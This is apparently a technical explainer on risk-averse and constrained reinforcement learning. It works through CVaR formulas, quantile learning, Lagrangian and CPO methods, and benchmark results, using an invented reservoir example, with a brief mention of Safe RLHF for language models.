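Calculating CVaR from its definition requires sorting the outcomes to find the worst ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that avoids the sorting:

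CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }

Here z is a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For holding at α = 10%, a target of 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 400 = −200. A target of 100 gives 100 − 10 × 0.05 × 500 = −150, which is the maximum. The best target is always a VaR. For any fixed z, the formula contains only an ordinary average, which reinforcement learning is good at maximising.

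CVaR also has a dual form, which keeps the ordinary average but changes the probabilities. A hypothetical adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest average it can produce. At α = 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of a flood from 5% to 50%, so the average return from holding falls to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150. At α = 5%, the adversary can make a flood certain.

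An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 10% behaves as if any bad outcome might be up to ten times as likely as estimated. This gives it some protection if the estimate is wrong, and links CVaR to robust MDPs, in which the designer specifies the possible transition probabilities directly. Designers can also constrain CVaR instead of maximising it.

### Learning the quantiles of the return

An ordinary agent stores only 75 for "hold", so it has no information about the tail. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes QR-DQN, which represents this distribution by N quantiles. Each quantile is a value that a given fraction of returns fall below.

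To learn the quantile at each level τ, the agent raises its estimate by τ times the step size after a return above the estimate and lowers it by (1 − τ) times the step size after a return below it. The two movements balance when a fraction τ of returns fall below the estimate.

Suppose that the agent uses 20 quantiles, at levels 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%, and that each estimate for "hold" starts at 75. At the 2.5% level, the average change per year is

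0.95 × 0.025 − 0.05 × 0.975 = −0.025

so the estimate sinks until it reaches −400. At the 7.5% level, the same calculation gives +0.025, so the estimate rises to 100, and the higher quantiles follow. The agent ends up with one quantile at −400 and nineteen at 100. Their average is 75, as before, but the average of the lowest two is −150, the CVaR at α = 10%. An agent that ranks actions by those two quantiles draws down.

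When decisions are linked, the agent does not wait for the full return. After each reward r, it looks up the quantiles of the next state, multiplies each one by the discount factor, adds r and uses the results as if they were observed returns:

r + γθⱼ(s′, a*)

where θⱼ is the j-th quantile and a* is the action with the highest mean in the next state s′. The rule is the counterpart of Q-learning with a set of numbers in place of one. A related method, IQN, takes the level τ as an input to the neural network, so the agent can look up any quantile. To act cautiously, it samples levels between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1, without any retraining.

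Repeating this update for a fixed policy brings the estimates closer to the true distribution. The proof measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Rawat notes that this guarantee fails when the agent keeps switching to the action that currently looks best. The means still converge, but the distributions may not, which is a problem for anyone using their lower ends to measure the worst outcomes.

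Scarce data are a further limit, because historical records contain few of the worst years. An agent that learns the tail of the distribution has to rely on a simulator or an assumption about the distribution's shape. The scarcity also limits statistical tests of CVaR forecasts.

Enwerem and colleagues combine quantile learning with a separate cost for breaking safety rules. Their agent, a simulated wheeled robot, has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or crossing restricted areas. They smooth the observed costs into an estimated distribution, calculate its CVaR and add a penalty based on it to the quantile-learning loss. They report more successful runs and fewer collisions than with methods that ignore risk. However, smoothing doesn't add information about the tail. In a small trial with a heavy-tailed distribution, they compare estimates from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples and caution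 that more samples may not improve the estimated distribution much.

### A small gain in an inventory simulation

Rawat tested cautious action selection on an inventory problem that resembles a small reservoir. The agent starts each of ten periods with between 0 and 15 units in stock and orders up to five more. Demand averages 3 units in 80% of periods and 10 in the other 20%. Rawat trained an IQN network for 50,000 simulated runs, then used it to choose actions either neutrally, using all quantiles, or cautiously, using only the lowest 5%. Rawat repeated the training ten times and evaluated each network on 50,000 runs.

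In the worst 5% of runs, the cautious version had an average return of −55.3, against −57.5 for the neutral one, an improvement of just under 4%. This required no extra training, but it hardly justifies calling the cautious version safe.

The problem itself may limit how much caution can help, because an agent that can order only five units per period cannot meet a demand of ten unless it has already built up stock. Rawat writes that sampling only the lowest quantiles gives a CVaR-optimal policy, which is true for a single decision but not in general for a sequence. The network learned its quantiles on the assumption that every later action would maximise the mean, so the cautious version chooses each action as if it would stop being cautious immediately afterwards. It also considers only the returns still to come.

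### Why the worst totals resist step-by-step planning

Ordinary planning works backwards. An agent finds the best action for the last year, uses that action's value to find the best action for the year before, and so on. This works for the mean because the best plan for the whole period contains the best plan for each part of it, but CVaR does not have this property.

Another invented reservoir runs for two years. In the first year it earns 0 or 200 with equal probability, whatever the operator does. In the second year the operator can draw down and earn 0, or hold and either earn 400 or lose 100 with equal probability. The operator wants to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes for the two-year total, which is its CVaR at α = 50%.

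| Plan for the second year | Possible totals | CVaR at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always draw down | 0 or 200 (50% each) | 0 |
| Hold only after earning 0 | −100 or 400 (25% each), 200 (50%) | 50 |
| Hold only after earning 200 | 0 (50%), 100 or 600 (25% each) | 0 |
| Always hold | −100, 100, 400 or 600 (25% each) | 0 |

The best plan is to hold after a poor first year and draw down after a good one. If the operator draws down after a poor year, every outcome in the worst half totals 0. Holding raises half of those totals to 400, which moves them out of the tail and more than makes up for the risk of losing 100.

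If the operator recalculates after the poor year, the worst half of the remaining outcomes averages −100 for holding and 0 for drawing down, so the operator abandons the plan. Researchers call this time inconsistency. An agent that works backwards makes the same mistake because it chooses the second-year action by considering only the second year.

### The exact method: a running total

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a way out. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott used it to turn the problem into ordinary planning by adding the running total of rewards to the state, a form of state augmentation. The method has two parts:

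1. Fix a target z and find the policy with the smallest average shortfall below it, given the water level and the total earned so far.
2. Repeat this for other targets, and keep the target and policy with the highest value of z − (1/α) × the average shortfall.

In the two-year reservoir with a target of z = 200, drawing down after a first year that earned 0 leaves a shortfall of 200. Holding leaves a shortfall of 300 or 0, which averages 150, so the agent holds. After a first year that earned 200, drawing down leaves no shortfall, while holding leaves 50 on average, so the agent draws down. The average shortfall over both years is 75, and the score is 200 − 2 × 75 = 50. Targets of 150 and 250 both score 25, so the method chooses the target of 200, which gives the best plan and its correct value.

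This accuracy requires solving a much larger planning problem, as is usual with state augmentation, and the running total has no natural upper limit. Godbout and Durand report that researchers consider the method inefficient in practice for this reason. The agent also has to search over targets and repeat the search for each new α.

### A cheaper method that can fail

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed to store a risk level in the state instead of the running total. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover it with a grid. The idea comes from the dual form. The adversary may multiply the probability of any complete course of events by at most 1/α. If the adversary uses part of this allowance in the first year, by multiplying the probability of the next state s′ by m(s′), only the remainder is available afterwards. The risk level for the following years is therefore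 α × m(s′):

CVaR_α(G) = min over m of Σ p(s′) m(s′) CVaR_{α·m(s′)}(G | s′)

where p(s′) is the original probability of the next state and the new probabilities p(s′)m(s′) add up to 1. For a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, the formula is exact. Chow and colleagues went further and let the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level inside the formula. They claimed that the result approaches the best policy as the grid becomes finer, and many later methods relied on this.

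Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that the claim is false. Their counterexample can be recast as a reservoir problem with α = 50%. A spring is wet or dry with equal probability. In a dry spring, the reservoir earns 10. In a wet spring, the operator can draw down the reservoir and earn 0, or hold the water, which earns 100 with probability 60% and loses 50 with probability 40%.

If the operator draws down in wet springs, every outcome in the worst half is 0, so CVaR is 0. If the operator holds, the worst half consists of losses of 50 (20% of all springs) and earnings of 10 (another 30%), so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. These are the only two plans, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

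The next table shows the same calculation from the adversary's side. The adversary can raise the probability of a wet spring to as much as 100%, and it uses the rest of its allowance on the outcomes of holding. The entries show the value of each plan after both changes.

| Adversary's probability of a wet spring | Draw down | Hold | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
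| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The operator must choose a plan first, and the adversary then picks the worst entry in that column, which is 0 for drawing down and −14 for holding. The method of Chow and colleagues reverses this order, so the adversary commits to a probability first and the agent responds with the better action. The adversary's best choice is then 60%, and the method returns a value of 4, which no plan can achieve. The error comes from swapping the order of the two choices, so a finer grid cannot remove it.

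A wrong value does not always lead to a wrong action, but it does in another example from Hau and colleagues. The numbers are the same as in the two-year reservoir, but the agent has no choice after earning 200 in the first year and has a third action available after earning 0. At α = 50%, the best policy is still to hold after earning 0, which gives a CVaR of 50. The method estimates a CVaR of 100 and chooses either to draw down or to take the third action, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues could make the loss arbitrarily large by changing the payoffs.

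They suggest that the error went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. Other researchers had extended the method and applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues say that comments from Yinlam Chow, the lead author of the 2015 paper, inspired their work. The main text of Rawat's 2026 survey still lists the 2015 method as a way to optimise CVaR exactly. The error does not affect methods that carry a running total.

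In the same paper, Hau and colleagues found that planning with risk levels is exact for VaR. The VaR formula maximizes the value over both the action and the way risk is split between states, so the order of these choices does not matter. VaR is therefore easier to plan for than CVaR, even though it fails a basic axiom of coherence that CVaR satisfies. The approach works least well for EVaR. A decomposition proposed by other researchers gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues corrected the formula for that case, but it still fails when the agent has to find the best policy.

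### Can a risk level ever be enough?

Godbout and Durand explain the error in the evaluation using the example with three actions. After a poor first year, the policy from the 2015 method draws down if the risk level is 50% or less and takes the third action if it is higher. The agent's risk level starts and stays at 50%, so it draws down. The worst case for drawing down is a poor first year, so the adversary would put all the probability on that. But this would raise the risk level to 100%, where the policy takes the third action. The calculation therefore never tests drawing down against its worst case.

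They prove that such errors never put the calculated value below the true CVaR. Every error therefore makes a policy look safer than it is, which is worse for a safety method than making it look riskier.

A policy that depends on the risk level can avoid this problem. In the same example, Godbout and Durand construct one that holds after a poor year when the risk level is at least 50% and draws down when it is lower. Its calculated value is 50, which is correct and the best possible. They leave open whether a suitable policy of this kind always exists for a given α.

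They do rule out a single policy that works for every α. The 2015 method had seemed to let the operator train once and then choose any degree of caution. In the example, the best action after a poor first year is to draw down if α is 25% at the start, to hold if it is 50%, and to take the third action if it is 75%. The risk level after that year is 50% in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and the risk level cannot choose the best action in each. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each degree of caution, which gives up one of the method's main advantages over a running total.

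### Risk over the whole course, at each step or in the long run

All the methods so far aim at a static risk measure, which the designer applies once to the total return. A nested risk measure applies CVaR at every step, to the reward plus the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[r + γV(s′)]

An agent can solve this by working backwards, without keeping a running total, and it has no reason to abandon its plan later. In the two-year reservoir, it draws down after a poor first year and sticks to that choice. However, that plan has a static CVaR of 0 instead of 50.

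Nested risk also builds up over time. Suppose the operator of the original reservoir holds for ten years, with no discounting and α = 10%. The static CVaR of the total is about 6, because the worst tenth of decades contain about two floods on average. The nested value is −1,500, because the adversary's allowance resets at each step. It can raise the chance of a flood to 50% every time, so the expected number of floods in the decade is five. The real chance of five or more is about 6 in 100,000. A designer who sets α = 10% at each step is therefore asking for far more caution over the decade than one who applies α = 10% to the total.

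Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has settled into a steady pattern. For a reservoir, this would be the average loss in the worst tenth of years over the long run.

| Version of CVaR at α = 10% | Hold | Draw down |
|---|---|---|
| Static, ten-year total | 6 | 700 |
| Nested, ten-year total | −1,500 | 700 |
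| Long-run, one year | −150 | 70 |

Long-run CVaR suits an operator who has to meet a yearly standard. It is less suitable where bad years cluster because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clustered ones. If floods occur in 5% of years, holding has a long-run CVaR of −150 whether the floods are spread out or arrive three years in a row. The difference would matter a great deal to a town whose savings cover only one flood, and the static CVaR of a ten-year total would reflect it.

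The method learns from a single continuous run, without knowing the transition probabilities or the distribution of costs. After each period, the agent makes three updates:

1. It adjusts its estimate of VaR, using the same kind of uneven step as in quantile learning.
2. It updates the value of the action it took, with a cost based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. This cost is the VaR estimate plus 1/α times the amount by which the period's cost exceeded it.
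3. It shifts its policy slightly towards the action that now has the lowest long-run cost.

The policy has to change more slowly than the VaR estimate, because each policy change alters how often the reservoir is full or empty, and so alters the VaR that the agent is estimating. If the policy changes suddenly, the agent could judge its actions against an outdated threshold.

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates keep up with the changing policy under certain conditions. One is that costs are continuously distributed, so the proof doesn't cover the invented reservoir, which has only two possible outcomes. Their guarantee for the policy itself is weaker. If the agent comes near enough, late enough in training, to a policy that is better than similar policies, it settles on that policy, but a much better one may exist elsewhere. They report that in simulations that included machine replacement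 and energy storage, the method came closer to the best CVaR on average than RED, an earlier algorithm for the same problem, and changed its preferred actions less often. RED has the stronger guarantee because it converges to the optimal CVaR, but only if the agent keeps trying all actions in all states in balanced proportions.

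## Setting limits on expected harm

An agent that maximises CVaR still combines revenue and harm into one number. A constraint separates them by having the agent maximise its average return only among policies whose expected harm stays below a limit. The designer states how much harm is acceptable instead of guessing how much revenue would offset it. Unlike a fixed penalty, the limit therefore keeps its meaning when electricity prices change.

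The standard model is the constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. It adds one or more cost signals to an ordinary MDP, with a limit for each. In the version that Kushwaha and colleagues give, the agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, …, Cₘ(π) ≤ dₘ

where J(π) is the expected discounted total of the reward under policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the same total for cost i, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost.

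Skalse and Abate's first theorem relied on the fact that expected returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The same fact makes a constrained MDP solvable. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later uses discounted. The problem becomes a linear programme, in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns:

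maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i
- Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P gives the transition probabilities. The equation for each state holds because the agent acts in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state, which is the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. This shrinks the cost totals by the same factor, so the limits should be multiplied by 1 − γ too, but their programme omits this adjustment.

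### A 1% flood limit

The invented reservoir has a single state, so the unknowns are just the share of years spent holding, x, and the share spent drawing down, y. With floods capped at 1% of years, the programme is

maximise 75x + 70y subject to 0.05x ≤ 0.01 and x + y = 1

The solution is to hold with probability 0.2 and draw down with probability 0.8. The mean is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 70 = 71, so the limit lowers the operator's mean by 4 a year compared with always holding.

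If the authorities relaxed the cap to 2%, the operator could hold in 40% of years and earn 72. One percentage point of flood risk is therefore worth 1 a year, or 100 per unit of probability. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It also comes out of a thought experiment in which the operator pays λ for each unit of flood probability above the limit and receives λ for each unit below it. The score is then

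70 + 5x − λ(0.05x − 0.01)

For λ below 100, always holding is the best response and scores 75 − 0.04λ. For λ above 100, never holding is best and scores 70 + 0.01λ. A policy within the limit never scores less than it earns, so the best score is at least as high as what any compliant policy can earn. The lowest of these best scores is 71, at λ = 100, which equals the solution of the linear programme.

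Like a fixed penalty of 100, this penalty alone doesn't determine the 20% plan, but the linear programme does because it keeps the limit as well as the penalty.

### A limit met by a coin toss

The best policy may have to randomise even when there is only one limit, as in the reservoir example. Kushwaha and colleagues make this point for problems with several limits. With m limits, some best policy randomises in at most m states and takes a fixed action in every other state, so in larger problems it randomises in only a small share of states.

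Whether this plan provides the safety a regulator wants depends on whether the 1% limit applies before or after the coin toss. The town faces a 1% chance of a flood that year before the toss, but 5% once the coin has come up "hold". If the limit applies every year to the risk that remains after the operator's decision, the plan breaks it one year in five, and the operator can comply only by drawing down every year.

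A random policy is also awkward to enforce. An inspector who sees the operator hold in four years out of ten might suspect cheating, but an operator who follows the policy and holds with 20% probability each year will do so at least that often in about 12% of decades. A fixed schedule of holding every fifth year has the same average risk, is much easier to check, and lets the town know in advance which years are riskier.

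An agent with more information may not need to toss a coin. Suppose a winter snow survey shows that 80% of years have little snow and a 1% chance of a flood, while the other 20% have deep snow and a 21% chance. The overall chance is still 5%. On average, holding earns 95 after a winter with little snow and loses 5 after one with deep snow. An agent that includes the survey in its state holds when there is little snow and draws down when the snow is deep. It earns 90 on average, and the town floods in 0.8% of years. This policy meets the limit without randomness and earns more than 71. So when a solution calls for a coin toss, the state may be missing information that would distinguish dangerous years from safe ones.

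### Learning the price by trial and error

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot write down the linear programme. It can instead learn the policy and the price together, by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and expected cost.
2. Improve the policy as if the reward were r − λc.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it otherwise, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.

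*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that this takes relatively small changes to the code of an ordinary learning method. Applying it to PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy, gives PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline in the field.

In the reservoir example, let η be 500 and suppose that the agent finds the best response to the current price in every round, drawing down when the two options tie. The price starts at zero, so the agent holds. Holding puts its flood risk 4 percentage points above the limit, which raises the price by 20 a round until it reaches 100 after five rounds. The agent then draws down, which puts its risk 1 point below the limit and lowers the price by 5 to 95. After that, the agent repeats a cycle of one round of holding, which raises the price to 115, and four rounds of drawing down, which bring it back to 95.

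Averaged over the cycle, the agent holds in 20% of rounds, floods the town in 1% of years and earns 71. But no single round uses the 20% plan, so an operator who stops training and installs the latest policy gets one that either floods the town in 5% of years or never holds at all.

The penalty weight λ can change just as abruptly. If a program holds the policy fixed and solves directly for the most effective λ, it gets zero when the estimated cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "bang-bang" response and propose a smoother one. Their method kept the average cost within the limit in all six settings they tested.

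### Why the price overshoots

Agents with neural networks change their policies gradually, so the cost responds to changes in the penalty weight with a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control engineering to explain the resulting oscillation. The update adds up all past excesses over the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The weight peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the weight falls, and the cost rises past the limit again. In one of their simulated robot tasks, the cost and the penalty weight oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a period apart.

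Proofs that the loop eventually finds the best compliant policy do not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit during training. They assume that the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. If e is the current excess of cost over the limit, the price becomes

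λ = max(0, K_I × (sum of past e) + K_P × e + K_D × (recent rise in e))

The first term is the old rule. The second lowers the penalty as soon as the cost drops, and the third raises it while the cost is still climbing toward the limit. In their equations, the learning process behaves like a weight on a spring, and the second term adds friction. They reported the best results to date on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, *Saute RL* describes a comparison in which the controller made no significant difference, even after considerable tuning.

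*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances to the measured harm and compensates for them. The older update rules are special cases of this controller, which was tested only in simulation. Other researchers want a separate penalty weight for each state, so that a full reservoir in spring has a higher weight than an empty one in August. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning these weights with a neural network makes the oscillation worse. The proposed remedy includes an extra penalty that responds to a violation immediately, before the weight has adjusted.

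### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty for harm. From the policies that are close to the current one and meet the limit, it selects the one with the highest estimated reward. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces expected harm as much as possible and ignores the reward.

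Suppose the reservoir agent starts by holding half the time, which gives a flood risk of 2.5%. Recovery steps reduce the share of holding to 20%. At that point no nearby policy that meets the limit is better, so the agent stays there. CPO can therefore settle on the mixed plan that the penalty-based agent reaches only on average.

The agent judges nearby policies from data gathered under the current one, so it meets the limit only approximately. The recovery step can also do lasting damage. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give an example with two decisions and a limit of zero, which can be adapted to the reservoir. Filling the reservoir in autumn is profitable, but leaves a choice in spring between a safe release and a dangerous delay. An untrained agent sometimes delays. It should learn to stop delaying, but it can also lower its risk by filling less often, and each recovery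 step does some of both. Wagner and colleagues prove that in their example the agent never takes the profitable first action more often than it did at the start, even once the danger has gone.

Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost, 75% in their main experiments. The rest of the permitted change can be used to improve the reward.

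### The same loop in language models

Researchers also use a learned weight on harm to train language models. Many models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, helpfulness provides the reward, harmfulness provides a separate cost, and a learned multiplier sets how much the cost counts against the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) presents Safe RLHF as a representative method and calls language model training an emerging and crucial use of safe reinforcement learning. The method limits average harm over many prompts, so a model can meet the limit and still occasionally give a dangerous answer.

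### Limits on averages, chances, steps and tails

That weakness belongs to the type of limit, whatever the application. Wachi and colleagues review seven ways to write a limit. They differ in whether it covers a total or each step, and in whether it must hold on average, with a given probability or with certainty. Three of the main types, together with a limit on CVaR, are:

- expected total cost: E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d
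- chance of any violation: P(the system enters an unsafe state at some step) ≤ δ
- every step: cₜ ≤ d at every step t, with probability 1
- CVaR of the total cost: CVaR_α(Σ γᵗcₜ) ≤ d, which for a cost means the average of the highest fraction α

The mixed plan for the invented reservoir causes flood damage of 400 in 1% of years and none in the rest. A steady-release plan never lets water over the dam, but it soaks the riverside fields, causing damage of 6 every year.

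| Limit | Mixed plan | Steady release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage of at most 5 a year | 4, passes | 6, fails |
| Water over the dam in at most 1% of years | 1%, passes | 0, passes |
| At most a 5% chance of water over the dam within ten years | 9.6%, fails | 0, passes |
| CVaR of yearly damage at α = 5% of at most 50 | 80, fails | 6, passes |
| Water never over the dam | Fails | Passes |

A limit on average damage would therefore permit the plan that occasionally floods the town and forbid the one that only soaks the fields.

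A limit on the expected number of violations can replace a limit on the chance of any violation, because, as Wachi and colleagues note, the chance is never greater than the expected number. An operator who must keep the ten-year chance of a flood below 5% can therefore limit the expected number to 0.05 floods per decade, which allows holding in 10% of years. The actual chance is then 4.9%. This limit is stricter than necessary when harm comes in clusters. If every bad spell brought five floods, the same expected number would imply a chance of only 1%.

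Converting a limit on total harm into a limit on each step is less reliable. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that limits harm at each step. To test it on a benchmark that limits total harm, the researchers multiplied each limit by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step. The two limits agree when harm is spread evenly over time, but a policy could use the whole budget in a short period, staying within the total limit while exceeding the per-step limit.

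Wagner and colleagues argue that limits on average harm suit problems such as wear and tear, where some harm is acceptable, but not catastrophes, for which they set the limit at zero. A zero limit creates a new difficulty for methods that adjust a penalty weight, because harm can never be below the limit and so the weight can never fall. The agent behaves dangerously for a long time if the weight starts too low, and stays overcautious permanently if it climbs too high.

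A limit on CVaR is a compromise, but it still has the problem that CVaR depends on the whole course of events. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) add the cost so far to the state, then search over targets much as Bäuerle and Ott's method does. For each target, the agent learns the best policy that meets the limit, and the program gradually focuses its search on the targets with the best results. They prove that this finds the best policy when there are finitely many actions and finitely many states, with the cost so far counted as part of the state. They say that earlier methods guaranteed only a policy better than similar ones.

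### How well learned policies keep to their limits

Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots that must reach goals without touching hazards. According to Stooke and colleagues, the main finding from OpenAI's 2019 Safety Gym benchmark was that simple Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty for harm, did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, reported similar results. Lagrangian methods were the safest, while methods in the CPO family earned more reward but broke limits more often, particularly with complex robots.

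In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. They trained every method ten times per setting, for 500 million steps, and counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Safe settings | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
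| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Sets the price with a controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits cost within each update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |

A method wins a setting if it earns the highest reward among the safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit most reliably but seldom earned the most reward. Subtracting costs from the reward worked in seven of the eight easiest settings but only two of the eight hardest, as one would expect when the penalty isn't retuned.

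The rankings in the table are less reliable than they look. Changing one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Results also vary between training runs. The margin of error on the final score was about 40% of the average with three runs per method and 22% with five.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for PPO-Lagrangian. Reward fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they loosened it to 35. The linear programme predicts this pattern. As the limit loosens, the agent first drops the precautions that reduce reward the most per unit of harm avoided, so each further loosening adds less reward.

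Final scores do not show how far an agent exceeded its cost budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this excess for four of the methods. P3O, which won the most settings, had the highest excess on seven of the eight easiest tasks. On one task, in which a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the whole budget. Three of the four methods broke the limit on that task during training, although all four met it at the end. PPO-PID overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either overshot, which supports the case for controllers, at least during training. After training, however, PPO-PID was safe in fewer settings than PPO-Lagrangian. Differences during training matter most for an agent that learns on a real system.

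### Average cost and the worst episodes

An average cost below 25 may still include some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* reports the costs of several methods on a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal. An ordinary price-based method had an average cost of 16.7, and 1% of its episodes cost more than 64. The controller version had a lower average, 13.7, but 1% of its episodes cost more than 83. Sauté, which tracks the remaining budget, averaged 0.2 and had no cost in at least 99% of episodes. In later tests by Tomilin and colleagues, Sauté was far less safe.

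Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes without any violation. They compared their method with ten others on seven tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five training runs each. One penalty-based method had an average cost of 17 on a navigation task, where 79% of its episodes were free of violations. On a swimming task its average cost was only 6.3, but just 33% of its episodes were free of violations, and that share varied widely between training runs. Their own method had an average cost of 18 on the navigation task, within the customary limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. CPO had no violations in 86% of its navigation episodes, but its final reward was negative.

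### Caution that prevents learning

Limiting CVaR instead of the average should reduce the number of very bad episodes, but it can also stop an agent from finding a good policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. A short path usually costs 2, but 15% of the time a guard is present and it costs 20. Its average cost is 4.7, which meets a limit on the average, but its cost in the worst 5% of cases is always 20, so it fails a limit on CVaR. A longer path always costs 4 and meets both limits.

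An agent that limited average harm took the short path in all ten training runs. An agent that limited CVaR found the long path in only six runs, and in only three when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs, it never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent overestimating the harm on the long path, an error it cannot correct if it avoids that path.

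The remedy treats chance and ignorance differently. The agent keeps several estimates of reward and of the CVaR of cost. Where the estimates disagree, the agent has learned little, so it explores as if the reward were at the high end and the cost at the low end. It still accounts for the risk from the guard, which is a matter of chance, but it tries unfamiliar routes. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one.

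They also tested the method on CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. The agent had to limit demand on the power grid while keeping a building within a degree of its target temperature. Outages occurred in about 10% of hours. The limit on total deviation from the target temperature was 720 over a month.

| Agent | Reward | Average cost | CVaR of cost, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the average | −606 | 773 | 861 |
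| Limits CVaR | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| Limits CVaR, explores optimistically | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

The first agent failed to meet even its limit on the average. The other two met the stricter limit but lost more than twice as much reward. Optimistic exploration recovered only a small part of the lost reward. It helped more during the outages, when the share of hours outside the temperature band was 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the first agent. McCarthy and colleagues aim for a policy that is safe after training, but they do not make the learning process safe and leave safe exploration to future work.

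### Why violations persist

Violations persist even with better algorithms, partly because the best policy usually lies right at the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the methods in its comparison struggled to stay safe because they oscillated at the limit.

Feng's MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), traces the problem to seeking the highest possible reward in every update. The agent estimates its expected harm from limited data. In the reservoir example, a policy that holds in 30% of years has a flood risk of 1.5%, above the 1% limit. Yet in a trial of 200 simulated years, it has about a 42% chance of causing two floods or fewer, which would make it appear to meet the limit. An agent that compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest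 reward among those that seem to meet the limit will tend to choose one that had a lucky trial.

Feng's algorithm uses the probability of a violation in each update, putting more weight on safety when a violation is likely. In the best case, it reduced violations by 99% compared with leading methods, with similar task performance. But an agent that allows for sampling error still has to estimate how large that error is, which is harder when there are fewer floods in the data.

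Wagner and colleagues found that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They suspect causes that all the methods share, such as rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. One is a filter that blocks dangerous actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter can also greatly reduce violations during training, while matching or exceeding the performance of constrained methods.

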